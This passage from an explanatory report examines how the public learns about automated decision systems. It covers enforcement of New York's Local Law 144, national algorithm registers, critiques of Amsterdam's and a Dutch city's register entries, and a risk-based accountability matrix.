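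Officials with more powers did find likely violations. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. The auditors found 17 potential violations in a review of 32 companies, while the department had found only one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's reviews.

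The department had particular trouble finding violations by employers that disclosed nothing. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), job applicants are often unaware that AI tools screen them. Enforcement that relies on complaints will therefore miss the most secretive employers, whose applicants don't know they have anything to complain about.

### Public registers

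An *algorithm register* is a public list in which organisations describe the systems they use. The Netherlands has a national register for government bodies, and some cities keep their own. In Britain, central government departments have to publish records in a standard format, with sections on the tool's performance, human review and appeals. Canada requires federal departments to complete and publish an impact assessment for automated decision systems, such as the one for sorting visitor visa applications. Canada has also kept a separate public register of AI systems since November 2025.

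The registers differ greatly in size. Canada's started with more than 400 systems. The British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 33 published records in the UK's register in January 2025, although the list has grown since. One Dutch city's register described 18 systems in use and two retired ones. These figures are hard to compare because the registers cover different kinds of software and government bodies.

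A count of entries is also of little use unless somebody knows how many systems exist. New York City publishes an annual list of its agencies' algorithmic tools, and a city spokesman said the March 2026 list was the longest so far. But state auditors found that the city relies on agencies to report their own tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), so a longer list could mean better reporting or just more software. The Australian regulator's method is better because it started with agencies that had legal authority to automate and checked which of them had disclosed anything.

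The table compares what the rules and registers ask for. "Authorities" means that the public doesn't get the information.

| Item | Kind | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Australia | Local Law 144 | Dutch, British and Canadian publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a system | Context | Affected people; public database, but without private deployers | Public | Candidates | Public |
| Purpose | Context | Public database | Kinds of decisions only | Candidates learn which qualifications the tool assesses | Public |
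| Input data | Context | Public database, briefly | Kinds of personal information | Kinds and sources, published or on request | Public, in varying detail |
| Target variable | System | Authorities | Not required | Not required | Often unclear |
| Training data | System | Authorities | Not required | Not required | Sometimes described |
| Accuracy | System | Deployers and authorities | Not required | Not required | Sometimes reported |
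| Results by group | System | Authorities, and deployers where appropriate | Not required | Public, by sex and by race or ethnicity | Rarely reported |
| Thresholds | Context | Not listed for deployers | Not required | Not required | Rarely reported |
| Role of staff | Context | Authorities, in some impact assessments | Only whether the program decides alone | Not required | Public, in general terms |
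| How often staff override the system | Context | Not listed | Not required | Not required | Rarely reported |
| Complaints and appeals | Context | Authorities, in some impact assessments | Not required | Not required | Procedure usually described, results rarely |

Authorities receive most of the information disclosed about these systems, while the public gets general descriptions of purpose and procedure. Almost no disclosures include thresholds or override rates, although these would often show whether the software or its use caused a problem. The rules also differ in which systems they cover. A benefits office that uses a simple program might have to describe it in an Australian privacy policy or a Dutch register, while the AI Act might not apply to the program.

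### Good intentions in Amsterdam's register

A register entry can be long and still leave out how well the system works. The philosopher Stefan Buijsman illustrated this in 2024 with Amsterdam's entry on a model that estimated whether the owner of a home was illegally renting it to tourists.

Under the heading "Performance", the city said it used a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and that such a model "can approximate reality quite well". It also described how it had tried to prevent the model from fitting its training data too closely. It did not report how often the model was right about new addresses. Buijsman notes that the same text could describe a model with 60 percent accuracy or one with 99 percent.

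Other parts of the entry had the same weakness. The city wrote that it used SHAP to show staff which features had raised or lowered a suspicion, but didn't say whether this helped them notice mistakes. It planned to use a standard toolkit to look for bias during a pilot, but did not choose among the toolkit's measures of fairness, which can conflict. It had given employees instructions and training so that they wouldn't trust the model too much, but reported no results.

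Buijsman calls this *process-based* transparency because it describes the steps developers took. He objects that nobody can reliably predict how a learned model will behave from the steps that produced it. The objection is less serious for rule-based programs, since a reader with the complete rules can work out the result for any case. However, few registers publish the rules in enough detail to do this.

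Model cards, which report test results, are the main *outcome-based* alternative. Buijsman prefers them but thinks they leave out too much of the decision process. In one pilot of software that detected cardiac arrest during emergency calls, the operators ignored the system, so its accuracy made no difference to the callers.

Buijsman also argues that people care about how an organisation treats them as well as whether it gets the right result. In a 2019 experiment by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, groups used an algorithm to divide goods among their members. A step-by-step explanation of the algorithm didn't make it seem fairer, but letting the groups discuss and change the result did, even though 80 percent of the groups left it unchanged. Buijsman takes this as support for giving people a say, but acknowledges that the algorithm may have seemed fairer because participants tried alternatives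 and found that it had already chosen the best one.

### Reporting values and results

Buijsman therefore proposes that organisations report which values they designed a system for and how far they achieved them. A report would have five parts, illustrated here with software that looks for fraud:

1. **The relevant values.** Besides catching fraud, these might include fairness and a real chance to contest an accusation.
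2. **What each value means in this case.** Fairness might mean that wrongful accusations are equally common in every group.
3. **How the organisation measures it.** It could compare the rates of wrongful accusations, both for the software alone and after staff have decided, to see where any difference between groups arises.
4. **The results**, including whether they stay the same over time.
5. **Conflicts between values**, and what the organisation chose. Catching more fraud may mean accusing more innocent people.

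To use invented numbers, Amsterdam might report that inspectors found illegal holiday rentals at 120 of the 400 addresses the model ranked highest, compared with 60 of 400 that staff had chosen without it. Residents would learn more about the model's usefulness from such a comparison than from the section on random forests.

The organisation would still choose the values and measures, and could pick those that make it look good. Buijsman replies that journalists and auditors could notice if an important value was missing, and that laws and the EU's ethics guidelines provide a starting point. But a misleading measure is harder to notice than a missing value. For example, he suggests counting how many mistakes an organisation corrects after people contest them, but a low count could mean either that the system makes few mistakes or that hardly anyone manages to appeal.

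A report on results also can't replace a description of how the organisation built and uses the system. Buijsman mainly wants the public to be able to judge whether the use of a system is legitimate, but finding the cause of a high error rate takes more detail, such as the target variable, training data and thresholds. Amsterdam's description of its model was therefore worth publishing, but it needed to include figures on the model's results.

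### Mapping a benefit decision from its register entry

In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) tested how much people could learn from a single register entry. They studied an unnamed Dutch city's entry on Avola, a rule-based program that helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare benefits.

The eight participants were four city employees, two people from civil society organisations, and two researchers from a municipal ombudsman's office, which handles complaints about the city. Six of them, including two of the city employees, took part in mapping workshops. Each received a large printed map of the decision process, which the study's researchers had drawn from the register and a few other public documents. The participants added what was missing and marked what they didn't understand.

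The entry gave more context than many others. It named the data sources and the laws behind the rules, explained that caseworkers made the final decision, and described how to complain. But it recorded the city's assessments of the risks to privacy and fundamental rights with only a "yes" for each. It omitted who had carried out each assessment, what they had found and which version of the software they had examined.

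The participants added different things to the map. City employees added the politicians who had commissioned the software and the register. The civil society staff added other ways to complain, and asked what the software's incident reports contained and whether anyone acted on them. The ombudsman's researchers added little. One said that the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power", and that ombudsmen were more interested in how a decision affected a citizen than in how the system worked.

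de Troya and colleagues then used a method from industrial safety called System-Theoretic Process Analysis. It starts with a loss to prevent, such as wrongly denying someone benefits. The analysts draw who controls and informs whom, look for actions that could be unsafe, and work out how these could lead to the loss.

In one scenario, a government database contains outdated information about an applicant, so the program Avola wrongly recommends refusing her application. The caseworker trusts the program because it "implements the law", and may also have to justify any departure from its recommendation. The applicant's complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for her case. If the city deals with every complaint separately, nobody notices that the same error keeps happening or asks the developer to correct it.

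The city let the researchers read its assessment of fundamental rights. They found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights, but little evidence that it worked well. The assessment mentioned legal tests of the software without describing them. In response to a question about how it measured errors, the city wrote that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them. A city employee suggested that the staff had lacked the expertise or resources to complete the assessment properly.

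The study used hypothetical scenarios and included no benefit recipients or developers, so it is weak evidence about Avola but good evidence of what the register entry left out. Someone denied benefits because of outdated data could have learned from the register which databases the city used, but not how a complaint would reach a person who could correct a recurring error.

Other research cited by de Troya and colleagues is also mixed. Rotterdam's Court of Auditors concluded in 2024 that it was unclear whom the city's register was meant to inform. Esther Nieuwenhuizen found that registers can have a "disciplinary effect", because officials who have to fill in an entry must find out which systems they use and what risks these pose. A register can therefore improve a system even if few citizens read it. But an organisation can publish an entry and then neglect it, as Amsterdam did with the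 welfare model Smart Check. Long after the pilot had failed, the entry still contained praise for the model.

The auditors and Nieuwenhuizen suggest writing registers more for ombudsmen, journalists and other watchdogs, who can use technical detail on the public's behalf. This would work best if each entry also kept a short, plain description and a contact for everyone else.

### Demands that rise with risk

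A city would waste money if it reported on a program for sorting lost property in as much detail as on one that decides on benefits. In *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making*, Krafft, Zweig and König propose four levels of accountability for different degrees of risk. Like Cofone and Strandburg, they use the principal-agent model, but they treat the affected person as the principal instead of the public as a whole.

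They measure risk in two dimensions, potential harm and the scope for *agency loss*. Potential harm depends on how serious a bad decision is and how many people it affects. The scope for agency loss is how far the system could depart from the affected person's legitimate interests. It is larger if people can't switch to another service or judge the results for themselves, if the system is complex enough to learn something unexpected, or if no human checks its decisions.

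The two dimensions form a matrix with five classes, from the lowest, where competition is enough, to the highest, where society may decide not to allow the system.

| Class | Accountability | Example | What must be open to examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Market | Software that picks clothes customers can return | Only the results customers see anyway |
| 1 | Outcome | Placement of adverts in a search engine | General information, and access to test the system from outside |
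| 2 | Objective-based | Selection of job applicants | The model and training data, or other proof that the system pursues acceptable goals |
| 3 | Process | Detection of breast cancer in scans | The whole development and testing process, with decisions that auditors can trace |
| 4 | None, because nobody may use the system | Possibly autonomous weapons | – |

A customer who dislikes a shirt that a model chose for her can return it, so she needs no information about the model. Someone who sees a few adverts can't tell whether a search engine favours its owner's products, but an outside tester can find out by running many searches. A job applicant can't tell whether hiring software discriminates against women, and the harm to her may be considerable, so somebody has to examine what the software selects for. A missed cancer can be fatal, which justifies the most thorough checks, possibly including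 a requirement to use only models that people can understand.

Robodebt would have rated as a serious risk on the matrix. Its software was simple, but it could do great harm, and people on benefits couldn't get them from anyone else. They also had trouble judging whether a debt was correct. A bank's customers are somewhat better protected because they can apply to another bank, though this helps less if the other banks bought the same scoring model.

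The classes are less convincing as a guide to what organisations should disclose. Krafft and colleagues put recruitment software in class 2, where auditors examine a system's goals but not the whole process. But auditors who examined only the model and its training data would have missed the hidden human scoring in the recruitment tool that Brännström and colleagues studied. Even in class 3, most of the checks concern how developers built and tested the system, and Krafft and colleagues mention neither staff instructions nor override rates. Those records can be quite cheap to keep, so it makes sense to require them well below the highest class.

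Krafft and colleagues describe their matrix as a guide without sharp boundaries, and expect regulators to examine each case in detail. Existing laws often let the organisation make the first judgement about whether its system is covered. A provider can decide that its system is exempt from the AI Act's high-risk rules, and a New York employer can decide that its hiring tool falls outside Local Law 144. The EU provider has to register its exemption, but the employer doesn't have to disclose its decision. If New York required employers to publish a short statement whenever they decided a tool was exempt, the city could check a sample of those decisions, and a missing audit report would be easier to interpret.
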